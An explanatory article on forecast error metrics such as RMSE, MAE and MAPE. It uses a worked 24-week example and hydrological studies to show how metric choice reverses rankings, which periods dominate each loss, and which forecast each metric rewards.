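# How the choice of error metric (RMSE, MAPE, MPE) can reverse forecast rankings, and which periods each metric weights most

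## What do RMSE, MAPE and MPE measure, and how can they disagree?

A forecast error metric is a formula that combines a set of forecasts and the actual values into a single number. People use these metrics to choose between forecasts. For example, a retailer might compare two software packages that predict sales, or a health agency might compare several models of next week's hospital admissions. They usually choose the one with the lowest average error.

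RMSE (root mean squared error) squares each forecast error before averaging. MAPE (mean absolute percentage error) expresses each error as a percentage of the actual value, ignoring its sign, and averages the percentages. MPE (mean percentage error) also averages percentages but keeps the sign, so forecasts that are too high can offset forecasts that are too low. As a result, two metrics can rank the same set of forecasts in opposite orders. Such reversals arise most easily when the test period (the dates on which forecasts are compared with outcomes) includes both a calm phase, where the series is nearly flat, and a turbulent phase, where it rises or falls fast.

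### Forecast errors in a 24-week example

All of these metrics score point forecasts, which are single numbers rather than ranges or probabilities. Write $y_t$ for the actual value on date $t$ and $f_t$ for the forecast of it. The forecast error is

$$e_t = f_t - y_t,$$

so a positive error is an over-forecast. Not everyone subtracts in this order. Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen, in the textbook chapter *Error measures*, choose forecast minus actual because a plus sign then matches the everyday idea of "too high", but they note that the opposite order is common in statistics and machine learning. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, use the opposite order, and so do teaching slides from DHIS2, a health-data software project, in which bias therefore equals minus the mean error. The order makes no difference to a metric that drops the sign. For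 one that keeps it, a reader who assumes the wrong order will mistake over-forecasting for under-forecasting.

Suppose the weekly number of cases of a disease stays at 100 for 18 weeks and then goes 200, 400, 800, 400, 200, 100. Forecaster A repeats the previous week's value, which is the usual baseline (a simple reference forecast). The count was also 100 in the week before the test period. Forecaster B is 25% too high in each of the 18 calm weeks and 20% too high in each of the six turbulent ones.

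| Week | Actual | A's forecast | A's error | B's forecast | B's error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 18 (each) | 100 | 100 | 0 | 125 | +25 |
| 19 | 200 | 100 | −100 | 240 | +40 |
| 20 | 400 | 200 | −200 | 480 | +80 |
| 21 | 800 | 400 | −400 | 960 | +160 |
| 22 | 400 | 800 | +400 | 480 | +80 |
| 23 | 200 | 400 | +200 | 240 | +40 |
| 24 | 100 | 200 | +100 | 120 | +20 |

Forecast A is always one week late. It has no error while the count is constant, but it is wrong at every step of the rise and fall. Forecast B predicts the wave with the right timing but always overstates it.

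### The metrics and their scores

A metric assigns each forecast a penalty, its loss, and then averages the losses over the $n$ dates of the test period. Mean squared error uses the square of the error as the loss, and RMSE is its square root:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t^2, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\text{MSE}}.$$

A's squared errors add up to 420,000 over 24 weeks, giving an MSE of 17,500 and an RMSE of 132.3. B's add up to 53,250, giving an MSE of 2,218.75 and an RMSE of 47.1. MSE is in squared units (here, squared cases), whereas RMSE is in the units of the data. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage et al., 2022) gives this as the reason many people prefer RMSE.

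On a single series, RMSE and MSE always rank forecasters the same way, because taking a square root never changes which of two positive numbers is larger. The rankings can differ when each metric is averaged over several series. If one forecaster has RMSEs of 1 and 7 on two series and another has 4.5 on both, the first has the lower average RMSE (4 against 4.5), but the second has the lower average MSE (20.25 against 25).

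Mean absolute error leaves the errors unsquared and drops their signs:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} |e_t|.$$

A's absolute errors total 1,400 and B's total 870, so the MAEs are 58.3 and 36.25. B again has the lower error, but by a smaller ratio than on RMSE.

MAPE divides each absolute error by the actual value before averaging:

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \left|\frac{e_t}{y_t}\right|.$$

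A has errors of 0% in 18 weeks, 50% in three weeks on the way up and 100% in three weeks on the way down. These add up to 450 percentage points, an average of 18.75%. B has errors of 25% in 18 weeks and 20% in six, which add up to 570 points, an average of 23.75%, so A ranks better on this metric.

The division causes trouble when an actual value is zero, because MAPE is then undefined. Hyndman and Koehler point out that this is an ordinary situation: one of their examples is the monthly sales of a lubricant in large containers, a series with months of no sales at all. According to Kolassa and colleagues, some forecasting software gets round the problem by silently leaving the zero dates out, which amounts to not caring whether the forecast for such a date was 100 or 1,000. Values merely close to zero produce enormous percentages, and the DHIS2 slides therefore restrict MAPE to series that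 stay well above zero and have a natural zero point. (Temperature in degrees Celsius has no such point, so a 10% error in it means little.)

One common fix is the weighted MAPE, which divides the sum of the absolute errors by the sum of the actual values. The sum of the actual values is the same for every forecaster, so on a single series the weighted MAPE ranks them as MAE does. In the 24-week example it is 35.9% for A and 22.3% for B, which reverses their ranking under the ordinary MAPE.

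The remaining two metrics keep the sign of the error:

$$\text{Mean error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t, \qquad \text{MPE} = \frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{e_t}{y_t}.$$

Mean error and MPE measure bias, a systematic tendency to forecast too high or too low, and scores nearer zero are better. A's under-forecasts while cases rise exactly cancel its over-forecasts while they fall, so its mean error is 0. Its MPE is positive because the same 400-case miss is −50% of a week with 800 cases and +100% of a week with 400. The three misses of −50% and three of +100% add up to +150 percentage points, an average of +6.25% per week. B never forecasts too low, so its mean error of +36.25 cases and MPE of +23.75% equal their unsigned counterparts.

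| Metric | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Better score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RMSE | 132.3 | 47.1 | B |
| MAE | 58.3 | 36.25 | B |
| MAPE | 18.75% | 23.75% | A |
| Mean error | 0 | +36.25 | A |
| MPE | +6.25% | +23.75% | A |

A's mean error of 0 is possible even with misses of 400 cases in two successive weeks, so its lead on the signed scores doesn't show that its forecasts were close.

### When a reversal can happen

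Any comparison of two forecasters on the same dates comes down to one sum. On each date, take A's loss minus B's loss, then add up these differences. A negative total puts A ahead and a positive total puts B ahead. With $L$ for the loss,

$$D = \sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[L(f^A_t, y_t) - L(f^B_t, y_t)\right],$$

and a reversal between two metrics means that $D$ is negative under one and positive under the other.

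For squared, absolute and percentage losses, this sum can be rewritten in a way that makes the source of the disagreement easy to see:

$$D = \sum_{t=1}^{n} w_t\left(|e^A_t| - |e^B_t|\right).$$

The bracket is the distance by which A missed the outcome minus the distance by which B missed it, and it is the same number whatever the metric. Only the weight $w_t$ changes. For MAE it is 1 on every date. For MAPE it is $1/y_t$, so a case of error counts for an eighth as much in a week with 800 cases as in a week with 100. For MSE it is $|e^A_t| + |e^B_t|$, the two misses added together, because $a^2 - b^2 = (a-b)(a+b)$. (RMSE follows MSE, as above.)

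These weights are never negative, so whoever is closer on a given date has the lower loss on that date under all three metrics. It follows that if A is at least as close as B on every date, and closer on some, then A has the lower RMSE, the lower MAE and the lower MAPE, and no choice among them can help B. A reversal among these metrics requires each forecaster to be closer on some of the dates. In the example A is closer in all 18 calm weeks and B in all six turbulent ones, which leaves the weights to settle the matter:

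| Loss | Calm phase (A minus B) | Turbulent phase (A minus B) | Total | Ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared | −11,250 | +378,000 | +366,750 | B |
| Absolute | −450 | +980 | +530 | B |
| Percentage points | −450 | +330 | −120 | A |

The calm phase contributes −450 to both the absolute and the percentage totals, since an error of 25 on a value of 100 is also 25%. In the turbulent weeks, dividing by the larger actual values cuts B's advantage from 980 to 330. This is less than A's advantage of 450 in the calm phase, so the ranking reverses.

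This kind of reversal requires the forecasters to be closer on different dates, but it also depends on how many dates of each kind the test period contains. Suppose the six turbulent weeks stay as they are and only the number of calm weeks changes. With 13 calm weeks or fewer, B is ahead on RMSE, MAE and MAPE. From 14 to 39, A has the lower MAPE and B still has the lower MAE and RMSE. At 40 calm weeks, A also takes the lead on MAE, but it needs 605, more than eleven years, to overtake B on RMSE. Neither forecaster gets better or worse as calm weeks are added, so whether A has the lower MAE depends partly on where the test period began.

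RMSE and MAE agree in the 24-week example, but a single date can make them rank forecasts differently. Kolassa and colleagues describe ten months of demand that alternate between 10 and 12. One forecaster always predicts 11 and is off by 1 each time. Another alternates between 9.5 and 11.5 and is always 0.5 too low. The alternating forecaster is closer in every month, so by the rule above it wins on both MAE (0.5 against 1) and MSE (0.25 against 1). When one actual value is changed from 10 to 20 and the forecasts stay the same, the alternating forecaster still has the lower MAE, 1.5 against 1.8, but now has the higher MSE, 11.25 against 9. It misses the changed month by 10.5, and the constant forecaster misses it by 9. MSE weights each month by the sum of the two misses, which is 19.5 in the changed month and 1.5 in each of the other nine.

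The original version of that example also contains a different reversal. The constant forecast of 11 has a mean error of 0 because its positive and negative errors cancel, while the alternating forecast has a mean error of −0.5 because its errors all have the same sign. A ranking by bias therefore favours the constant forecast, even though it was further from the outcome in all ten months.

The direction of errors can affect a ranking even when the errors don't cancel, if the metric treats over-forecasts and under-forecasts differently. Symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) does this because it divides the absolute error by the average of the forecast and the actual value. Kolassa and colleagues calculate that when the actual value is 10, a forecast of 9 has an sMAPE of 10.5% and a forecast of 11 only 9.5%. A forecast of 11.05 is further from the actual value than a forecast of 9, yet its sMAPE is lower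 (10.0%). A reversal therefore requires the two forecasters to be better on different dates or to err in different directions.

A longer test period does not guarantee that the metrics will agree. Cerqueira (2025) writes in *ModelRadar* that most metrics agree on the best model when the sample is large enough, which is plausible where one model's forecasts are closer to the actual values in nearly every period. But if the 24 weeks were repeated a hundred times, every average in the table of scores would stay the same, and the rankings would still reverse. More data makes each metric's ranking less dependent on luck, but it does not make the rankings agree if the forecasters are good at different things.

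### A reversal on real data

*Quantum-classical hybrid models based on error correction for time series forecasting* (de Carvalho, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern. The paper compares several models, including a single ordinary neural network and a hybrid in which a quantum-computing model makes the first forecast and an ordinary network corrects it. One of the seven series they forecast is the yearly number of sunspots, which swings between peaks and near-zero troughs. On this series, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the hybrid's MSE was about 4% higher than the single network's (0.0109 against 0.0105), but its MAE was 13% lower (0.0768 against 0.0885) and its MAPE was just over half as large (58.95% against 110.82%).

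Their running totals of the loss over the test period show how this happened. The hybrid had the smallest accumulated squared error until the last trough in the series, and its misses from there on moved it into last place. It stayed ahead on MAPE throughout because it had come closer than the single network to the lowest values, where dividing by a tiny actual value makes percentage errors very large. The hybrid also beat the pair of ordinary networks on MAPE (58.95% against 62.01%), although the pair was well ahead on MSE and MAE.

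This case is modest evidence, since the test period covered fewer than 40 years and the gap in MSE was small. Three models on seven series give 21 pairwise comparisons, and in 19 of them the same model had the lower MSE, MAE and MAPE. Both exceptions came from the sunspot series.

### Which metrics people have used

Academics and firms have tended to use different metrics. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) found 57 papers in the 2008 volumes of two forecasting journals that scored forecasts with an average loss. Of these, 44 used squared error, 23 absolute error and 13 percentage error (some used several). In the surveys of firms and other organisations that Gneiting collected, the share of respondents using squared error fell from 27% in 1982 to 9% in 2007, while the share using percentage error rose from 9% to 44%. Botchkarev (2018), in *Performance Metrics (Error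 Measures) in Machine Learning Regression, Forecasting and Prognostics*, gives somewhat different figures for 1982 and warns that the surveys differed in method, so only the broad trend is reliable.

Later evidence on firms is second-hand. SAS's *More on forecasting benchmarks* (2012) reports a consultancy's finding that 67% of respondents used MAPE or weighted MAPE, which give different winners in the 24-week example. Tichy, in *Mean Absolute Percentage Error (MAPE) has served its duty*, cites a 2018 Gartner survey in which MAPE was the most popular metric in sales and operations planning. Machine-learning researchers commonly use MSE and MAE instead. For example, *TimeRecipe* (2025), a benchmark of forecasting models, scores most of its datasets with those two metrics.

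## Which dates carry the most weight under each metric?

RMSE, MAE and MAPE each average over every date in the test period, yet a few dates often supply most of the total. The loss share of a date is the loss on that date divided by the forecaster's total loss:

$$s_t = \frac{L(f_t, y_t)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f_i, y_i)}.$$

Each loss share is calculated for one forecaster under one metric. The shares of all the dates add up to 100%, and a phase's share is the sum of its dates' shares. If a forecaster made no error on a date, that date's share is zero, however important the date was.

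### Loss shares in the 24-week example

The table gives each week's share, in percent, of the two forecasters' losses.

| Week | Actual | A, squared | A, absolute | A, percentage | B, squared | B, absolute | B, percentage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 18 (together) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21.1 | 51.7 | 78.9 |
| 19 | 200 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 11.1 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 400 | 9.5 | 14.3 | 11.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 | 3.5 |
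| 21 | 800 | 38.1 | 28.6 | 11.1 | 48.1 | 18.4 | 3.5 |
| 22 | 400 | 38.1 | 28.6 | 22.2 | 12.0 | 9.2 | 3.5 |
| 23 | 200 | 9.5 | 14.3 | 22.2 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| 24 | 100 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 22.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 3.5 |

A missed by 400 cases in both the peak week and the week after it. These two weeks make up 76% of A's squared error, 57% of its absolute error and 33% of its MAPE. Weeks 22 to 24, when cases were falling, make up 67% of its MAPE. Week 24, with a miss of 100 cases, adds twice as much to A's MAPE as the peak week.

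The six turbulent weeks account for 79% of B's squared error, and the 18 calm weeks account for 79% of its percentage error (the match is a coincidence). Even if B forecast those six turbulent weeks perfectly, it would only tie A on MAPE, because its calm-week errors alone total 450 percentage points, an average of 18.75% over the 24 weeks, which is A's score. The same improvement would cut B's RMSE from 47.1 to 21.7.

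A ranking depends on the difference between the two forecasters' losses on each date, so the date with the largest share of the loss doesn't always contribute most to the gap between them. A's squared loss is the same in week 21 (the peak) and week 22, but B missed by 160 in week 21 and by only 80 in week 22. The gap in squared loss is therefore wider in week 22 (153,600) than in week 21 (134,400).

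These gaps also explain why A needs 14 calm weeks to lead on MAPE, 40 on MAE and 605 on RMSE. In percentage error, B has an advantage of 330 points from the turbulent phase, and each calm week adds 25 points to B's total and nothing to A's. In absolute error, B's advantage is 980 cases and each calm week adds 25 to its total. In squared error, the advantage is 378,000 and each calm week adds 625.

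### How the weight of a date changes with the level of the series

The example's errors are invented, and a general rule needs some assumption about how errors behave. Suppose that the typical size of an error grows as a power of the level of the series, with $c$ a constant:

$$|e_t| \approx c\,y_t^{\,b}.$$

Then the typical squared loss grows as $y_t^{2b}$, the absolute loss as $y_t^{b}$ and the percentage loss as $y_t^{b-1}$.

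If $b = 0$, errors are equally large at every level. If $b = 1$, the percentage error is the same at every level, as it is for B within the turbulent phase. A value of 0.5 is natural for counts of independent events, because their random variation grows as the square root of the expected count. The table compares a date at level 800 with a date at level 100, where the typical error is 20.

| $b$ | Typical error at 800 | Squared loss at 800, relative to 100 | Absolute loss, relative | Percentage loss, relative |
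| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 56.6 | 8 | 2.8 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 160 | 64 | 8 | 1 |

For any $b$ between 0 and 1, squared error gives more weight to high-level dates and percentage error gives more weight to low-level dates. With $b = 0.5$, one week at 800 adds as much squared error as eight weeks at 100, while one week at 100 adds nearly three times as much percentage error as a week at 800. MSE weights all levels equally only if $b = 0$, and MAPE only if $b = 1$.

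River flow gives a rough estimate of $b$. *On the use of streamflow transformations for hydrological model calibration* (Thirel, Santos and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1993 paper by Chiew and colleagues, who raised both simulated and recorded flows to the power 0.2 before comparing them. In many temperate catchments (the areas of land that drain into a river), this made the errors about equally variable at all flow volumes. A small error $e$ in a flow $y$ changes $y^{0.2}$ by about $0.2\,y^{-0.8}e$. For that change to stay the same size at every flow, $e$ has to grow as $y^{0.8}$, so $b$ is about 0.8. An eightfold rise in flow then multiplies the typical squared loss by 28 and the typical percentage loss by 0.66. A hundredfold rise, which is fairly common in rivers that rise and fall quickly, multiplies the squared loss by about 1,600 and the percentage loss by 0.4.

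The power rule describes typical errors, and individual dates can depart from it. Forecaster A's error depends on how much the series has just changed, so when the level is 100, the error is 0 in the calm weeks and 100 in week 24. If cases had dropped straight from 800 to 100, A would have missed by 700 on a low-level date, giving that date both the largest squared loss and the largest percentage loss (700%) of the wave. Squared error therefore gives the most weight to dates with large errors, which are often dates at a high level. MAPE gives the most weight to dates whose error is large relative to the actual value, which happens most easily when the actual value is small.

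### Percentage error on the way up and on the way down

Forecast A was exactly one week late throughout. Its percentage errors were 50% in each week that cases doubled and 100% in each week that they halved, because MAPE divides by the actual value, which is larger than the forecast when cases rise and smaller when they fall.

Suppose a series grows by a factor $g$ each week. A forecast that repeats last week's value is then $y/g$, and its percentage error is $1 - 1/g$. If the series instead shrinks by the same factor each week, the forecast is $gy$ and the percentage error is $g - 1$, which is $g$ times as large.

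| Weekly factor | Error while rising | Error while falling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.25 | 20% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | 75% | 300% |
| 10 | 90% | 900% |

Percentage errors in the rising column can't exceed 100%, because a sensible forecast of a positive quantity is never below zero and so can fall short by at most the whole actual value. Percentage errors from over-forecasts have no upper limit.

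A forecast of zero on every date has a MAPE of exactly 100%, so *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* points out that it can look better than a real forecast whose errors go above 100%. This can happen even when the real forecast isn't absurd. In the six turbulent weeks of the example, repeating the value from two weeks earlier would give errors of 50%, 75%, 75%, 0%, 300% and 300%, an average of 133%. Forecasting zero cases throughout the epidemic would therefore have a lower MAPE, although the two-week-old values are better than zeros on both MAE (317 against 350) and RMSE (389 against 418).

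MAPE treats over-forecasts and under-forecasts alike when they miss by the same number of cases, but not when they miss by the same ratio. If the actual value is 400, forecasts of 300 and 500 are both 25% off, while forecasts of 200 and 800, half and double the actual value, are 50% and 100% off. Tabataba et al. (2017), in *A Framework for Evaluating Epidemic Forecasts*, report critics' view that MAPE penalises a large over-estimate more than any under-estimate, but conclude from their own plots that it grows symmetrically around the observed curve and is fair in both directions. The critics' comparison, by ratio, is the relevant one for a late forecast of a series that grows and shrinks by ratios, as epidemics tend to.

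Symmetric MAPE assigns the same error, 66.7%, to a forecast of half the actual value and a forecast of double. The three falling weeks then make up 50% of A's loss, down from 67% under MAPE. A still ranks first, with 16.7% against 21.2% for B. However, equal misses in cases no longer have equal errors, so when the actual value is 10, a forecast of 9 has a larger error than a forecast of 11.

*Foundation or Formula?* (2026) attributes a change in the ranking of forecasting methods to MAPE's asymmetry between over- and under-forecasts. The paper compares TimesFM-3, a pretrained forecasting model from Google, with classical statistical methods on series simulated from eight processes. On one of these, the seasonal naive method, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous seasonal cycle, had the lowest MAPE (2.36), followed by TimesFM-3 (2.80) and AutoARIMA, an automatically selected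 statistical model (2.86). Under MASE, which divides a method's MAE by that of a simple baseline, AutoARIMA came first at every series length from 48 observations upwards. The asymmetry may well be the cause, but this comparison can't isolate it, because MAPE also gives more weight to dates with low actual values, while MASE weights every date in a series equally. That difference could reorder the methods even if each of them over-forecast as often as it under-forecast.

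As a date's actual value approaches zero while its forecast error stays the same, its share of the percentage loss approaches 100%. *Foundation or Formula?* excludes one process from MAPE entirely because every series simulated from it contains an actual value of exactly zero. The paper also reports that the error measures disagreed most on this process.

### Why RMSE depends on how unevenly errors fall

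MAE and RMSE both start from the absolute errors, and an exact identity connects them:

$$\text{MSE} = \text{MAE}^2 + \text{Var}(|e|).$$

The variance of any set of numbers is the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean. For absolute errors, the mean of the squares is the MSE and the square of the mean is MAE squared, so MSE equals MAE squared plus the variance of the absolute errors. Brassington (2017), in *Mean absolute error and root mean square error*, uses this identity to explain why a few outliers affect RMSE so strongly in ocean forecasting. Outliers raise the variance term, which MAE leaves out.

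For A, the MSE of 17,500 is the sum of the squared MAE (3,403) and the variance of the absolute errors (14,097), so the variance accounts for 81% of it. For B, the variance accounts for 905 of 2,219, or 41%. If two forecasters have the same MAE, the one whose absolute errors vary less has the lower RMSE.

The ratio of RMSE to MAE therefore gives a quick estimate of how concentrated the errors are from the two averages alone. It is 1 if every error is the same size, and $\sqrt{n/k}$ if all the error falls equally on $k$ of the $n$ dates. A's ratio of 2.27 corresponds to all the error falling equally on 4.7 of the 24 weeks, and B's ratio of 1.30 corresponds to 14.2 weeks. Brassington shows that unbiased, normally distributed errors have an MAE of about 0.8 times the RMSE, which gives a ratio of 1.25, close to B's and far below A's.

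Brassington recommends MAE for monitoring forecasts in real time, when some observations are likely to be faulty, but says RMSE might be better for a large, quality-controlled sample if large errors matter most.

### Loss shares measured in rivers

Hydrologists have measured loss shares on a large scale because they routinely compare simulated river flow with decades of daily gauge readings. Many rivers run low for most of the year and flood for a few days, much like the long calm phase and short wave in the example.

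Newman et al. (2015), in *Regional variability in hydrologic model performance*, modelled daily flow in 671 river basins across the contiguous United States. They used a snow model and a soil-moisture model that the US National Weather Service uses for its river forecasts, and tuned 20 of the parameters in each basin to minimise RMSE over about 5,500 days. They then ranked the days by squared error and added up the largest squared errors. The table gives the results for the median basin. For comparison, the last column shows the results expected from 5,500 errors drawn from a single normal distribution.

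| Worst days | Part of the record | Share of squared error, median basin | Share if errors were normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.02% | 8.3% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 33% | 2% |
| 100 | 2% | 70% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 96% | 62% |

In the median basin, 100 days out of fifteen years accounted for 70% of the squared error, while the 4,500 days with the smallest errors accounted for 4%. In 15 basins, a single day accounted for at least half of the squared error. These simulations use observed weather as input, so their errors don't include the ones a forecaster would also make in predicting rain.

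Squared error was most concentrated in the dry high plains and desert southwest, where a few sporadic storms produce most of the high flows. Errors were spread more evenly in basins with deep snow. Newman et al. measured this with an index called E50, based on the number of days it takes to reach half the total squared error. Regions with deep snow or frequent rain needed roughly ten times as many days to reach that point as the high plains and desert southwest. Basins where the ten worst days made up a larger share of the error also tended to score worse on data not used for tuning.

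Other hydrological studies report similar results. *How many models do we need to simulate hydrologic processes* (Knoben, Raman and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2008 study of one basin by Clark and colleagues in which 10 of about 4,000 time steps accounted for some 70% of the total error. The weight on high flows affects a model's parameters as well as its score. *Which range of streamflow data is most informative in the calibration* describes an hourly model of 658 catchments in the United States and France. Calibrating it on only the highest half of the flows gave similar parameters to using the whole record, and the top 10% of flows had the most influence.

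### Moving the weight to other dates

Hydrologists who care about droughts often transform the flows before computing the squared error, so that low-flow days count for more. The power rule extends to this case. If both the simulated and the recorded flow are raised to a power $\lambda$, a typical squared loss grows approximately as

$$y_t^{\,2(b+\lambda-1)},$$

where $\lambda = 0$ stands for taking logarithms. With $b = 0.8$, an eightfold rise in flow multiplies the squared loss by 28 for untransformed flows, by 3.5 for square roots and by 0.44 for logarithms. With inverse flows ($\lambda = -1$) the loss at the higher flow is about 150 times smaller.

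Some transformations that seem to favour low flows still give high flows more weight. *A review of efficiency criteria suitable for evaluating low-flow simulations* (2011) found that, across 940 French catchments, high flows contributed significantly to most of the criteria that hydrologists recommend for low flows. Squared error on inverse flows was an exception and depended mainly on the lowest 20% of flows, on average.

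Thirel and colleagues tested how this affects the simulations. They tuned the same model of 325 French catchments repeatedly, using up to 11 transformations, and recorded which version came closest to the actual flow on each day. Extreme transformations, such as squared or inverse squared flows, produced versions that did well at one end of the flow range and poorly elsewhere. Logarithms and the power 0.2 produced versions that did well at medium flows and acceptably at the extremes. This fits a $b$ of about 0.8, at which the power 0.2 gives every flow level roughly equal weight.

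### How much a score depends on which dates happen to be included

If a few days carry most of the loss, a model's score can change a lot when the test period gains or loses one of them. Knoben and colleagues report that Clark and colleagues measured this in 2021 on the same 671 basins, using the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) and the Kling-Gupta efficiency (KGE). NSE is 1 minus the ratio of the model's MSE to the MSE of always predicting the average flow, so on one basin and period it ranks models exactly as MSE does. KGE combines the correlation between simulated and actual flow with how well the model matches the flow's average and variability. A perfect score is 1 on both. In most basins the uncertainty interval around a score was wider than 0.10, which is larger than the differences many studies treat as meaningful.

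These intervals come from resampling. A program builds 1,000 artificial records by drawing whole years at random from the real record, with repeats allowed, and computes the score on each. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those scores shows how much the score depends on which years are drawn.

Knoben and colleagues compared 36 models in 559 basins. Almost every model had the highest KGE in at least one basin. But when they treated any model whose score fell within the best model's uncertainty interval as its equal, 4 models were enough to cover 95% of the basins and 10 covered them all. This doesn't prove that the other models are redundant, since a wide interval makes it easy to count as equal to the best, but it does suggest that many of the wins depended on which years were in the record.

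Larger differences between models are more robust. Gründemann, Knoben and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking large-domain model performance under sampling uncertainty*, compared the US National Water Model with 17 simple benchmarks in about 4,900 basins. One benchmark, for example, predicts the average flow for each calendar day. On KGE, the National Water Model beat the best benchmark in 69% of the basins where its developers had tuned it and in 53% of the others. In roughly 70% of basins the two intervals didn't overlap at all, so the winner was clear despite the uncertainty about dates. (They picked the best of the 17 benchmarks after seeing the scores, which gives the benchmarks some advantage.)

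When Gründemann and colleagues repeated the comparison with NSE instead of KGE, the National Water Model won in 79% of the tuned basins and 63% of the others, about ten percentage points more in each group. Their preliminary explanation is that in some basins the benchmarks matched the average flow better than the model did but followed changes in flow much less closely, which NSE penalises more heavily than KGE does.

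## What kind of forecast does each metric reward?

Loss shares describe errors after the outcomes are known, but a forecaster has to choose a number beforehand. When the outcome is uncertain, several numbers may be reasonable, and which one scores best on average depends on the metric. Two forecasters with the same knowledge can therefore rank in one order on RMSE and the reverse order on MAPE.

The 24-week series reaches 400 cases twice, once on the way up, when 800 followed, and once on the way down, when 200 followed. Suppose a forecaster sees 400 cases, can't tell whether the wave has peaked, and thinks a doubling and a halving are equally likely. The table shows how three possible forecasts would score over many such weeks.

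| Forecast for next week | RMSE | MAE | MAPE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 424 | 300 | 37.5% |
| 400 | 316 | 300 | 75% |
| 500 | 300 | 300 | 93.75% |

The average of the two outcomes, 500, has the lowest RMSE, even though it is certain to be wrong by 300 cases. Every number from 200 to 800 has the same MAE. MAPE is lowest for 200, which ignores the possibility of a doubling. A forecast of 800 when 200 cases occur is 300% off, while a forecast of 200 when 800 occur is only 75% off, so a forecaster minimizing MAPE should report 200 unless the probability of a doubling exceeds 80%.

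### Why the best number differs

The target of a metric is the feature of the forecaster's probability distribution that minimizes expected loss when reported. Here $Y$ is the unknown outcome, $f(y)$ is the probability density the forecaster assigns to it, and $x$ is the number reported.

For squared error, the expected loss splits into two parts:

$$E\left[(x-Y)^2\right] = \text{Var}(Y) + (x - E[Y])^2.$$

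The report has no influence on the variance, and the second part is zero when $x$ equals the mean. The target is therefore the mean. (Some other losses share this target.)

Raising a forecast by a small amount $\delta$ increases the absolute error by $\delta$ if the outcome is below the forecast and reduces it by $\delta$ if the outcome is above. Raising the forecast therefore lowers the expected absolute error as long as the outcome is more likely to be above the forecast than below it. The two are equally likely at the median, so forecasting the median minimizes the expected absolute error.

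The same step works for percentage error, except that the change is now $\delta/y$, so low outcomes matter more. Raising the report stops paying when

$$\int_0^x \frac{f(y)}{y}\,dy = \int_x^\infty \frac{f(y)}{y}\,dy.$$

This makes $x$ the median of the distribution with density proportional to $f(y)/y$. Dividing by $y$ shifts probability towards low outcomes, so the new median is below the ordinary one unless the forecaster is certain (or, as with the two-outcome week, the ordinary median is a whole range of values). Gneiting proves more generally that if a loss is multiplied by a weight that depends only on the outcome, the target is still the same feature, such as the mean or median, but of the distribution reweighted by that weight. For example, squared percentage error is squared error with a weight of $1/y^2$, so its target is the reweighted mean $E[1/Y]/E[1/Y^2]$.

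Even when a distribution is symmetric, so that its mean and median are equal, MAPE can favor a forecast below both. *Error measures* illustrates this with the roll of a fair die, whose average is 3.5. Over many rolls, a constant forecast of 4 has a MAPE of 81%, 3.5 has 71%, 3 has 61% and 2 has 52%. The forecast of 2 does best because MAPE weights each face by its reciprocal, which gives faces 1 and 2 61% of the total weight. RMSE instead ranks 3.5 ahead of 2, with errors of 1.71 and 2.27.

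Kolassa (2020) made this argument in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, a commentary on the M4 forecasting competition. A later commentary, *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022), restates it with a gamma distribution, a skewed distribution often used for demand. When mean demand is 2, the best forecast is 2 under MSE, 1.678 under MAE and 0.693 under MAPE.

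The 2022 commentary also adds up the forecasts for two such products, as a retailer would when planning for a whole region. If the two demands are independent, the forecast that minimises expected MAPE for the total is 2.674, almost twice the sum of the separate MAPE-minimising forecasts (1.386). The expected total is 4. The mean of a total always equals the sum of the individual means, but medians usually don't add up this way when distributions are skewed. In this example, a company that sums product forecasts tuned to minimise MAPE will plan for about a third of its expected sales.

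### The targets move apart as uncertainty grows

The lognormal distribution shows how the size of the disagreement depends on the forecaster's uncertainty. Suppose that $\ln Y$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$, so the median of $Y$ is 1. About two thirds of outcomes are within 10% of the median when $s = 0.1$, and between 0.61 and 1.65 when $s = 0.5$.

The mean of this distribution is $\exp(s^2/2)$, a standard result. To find the target of MAPE, write $u = \ln y$. Dividing the density by $y$ means multiplying it by $e^{-u}$, and completing the square gives

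$$-\frac{u^2}{2s^2} - u = -\frac{(u+s^2)^2}{2s^2} + \frac{s^2}{2}.$$

The reweighted distribution of $u$ is therefore still normal with the same spread, but its centre has moved from 0 to $-s^2$. Its median is $\exp(-s^2)$ on the original scale.

| Metric | Best report | $s = 0.1$ | $s = 0.5$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RMSE | $\exp(s^2/2)$ | 1.005 | 1.133 |
| MAE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MAPE | $\exp(-s^2)$ | 0.990 | 0.779 |

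The best forecast for RMSE is 1.5% higher than the best forecast for MAPE at $s = 0.1$ and 45% higher at $s = 0.5$.

Suppose three forecasters all know that $s = 0.5$, and each picks a different one of these numbers and always reports it. Their expected scores are as follows.

| Report | RMSE | MAE | MAPE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.133 | 0.604 | 0.447 | 50.5% |
| 1 | 0.618 | 0.434 | 43.4% |
| 0.779 | 0.700 | 0.475 | 38.3% |

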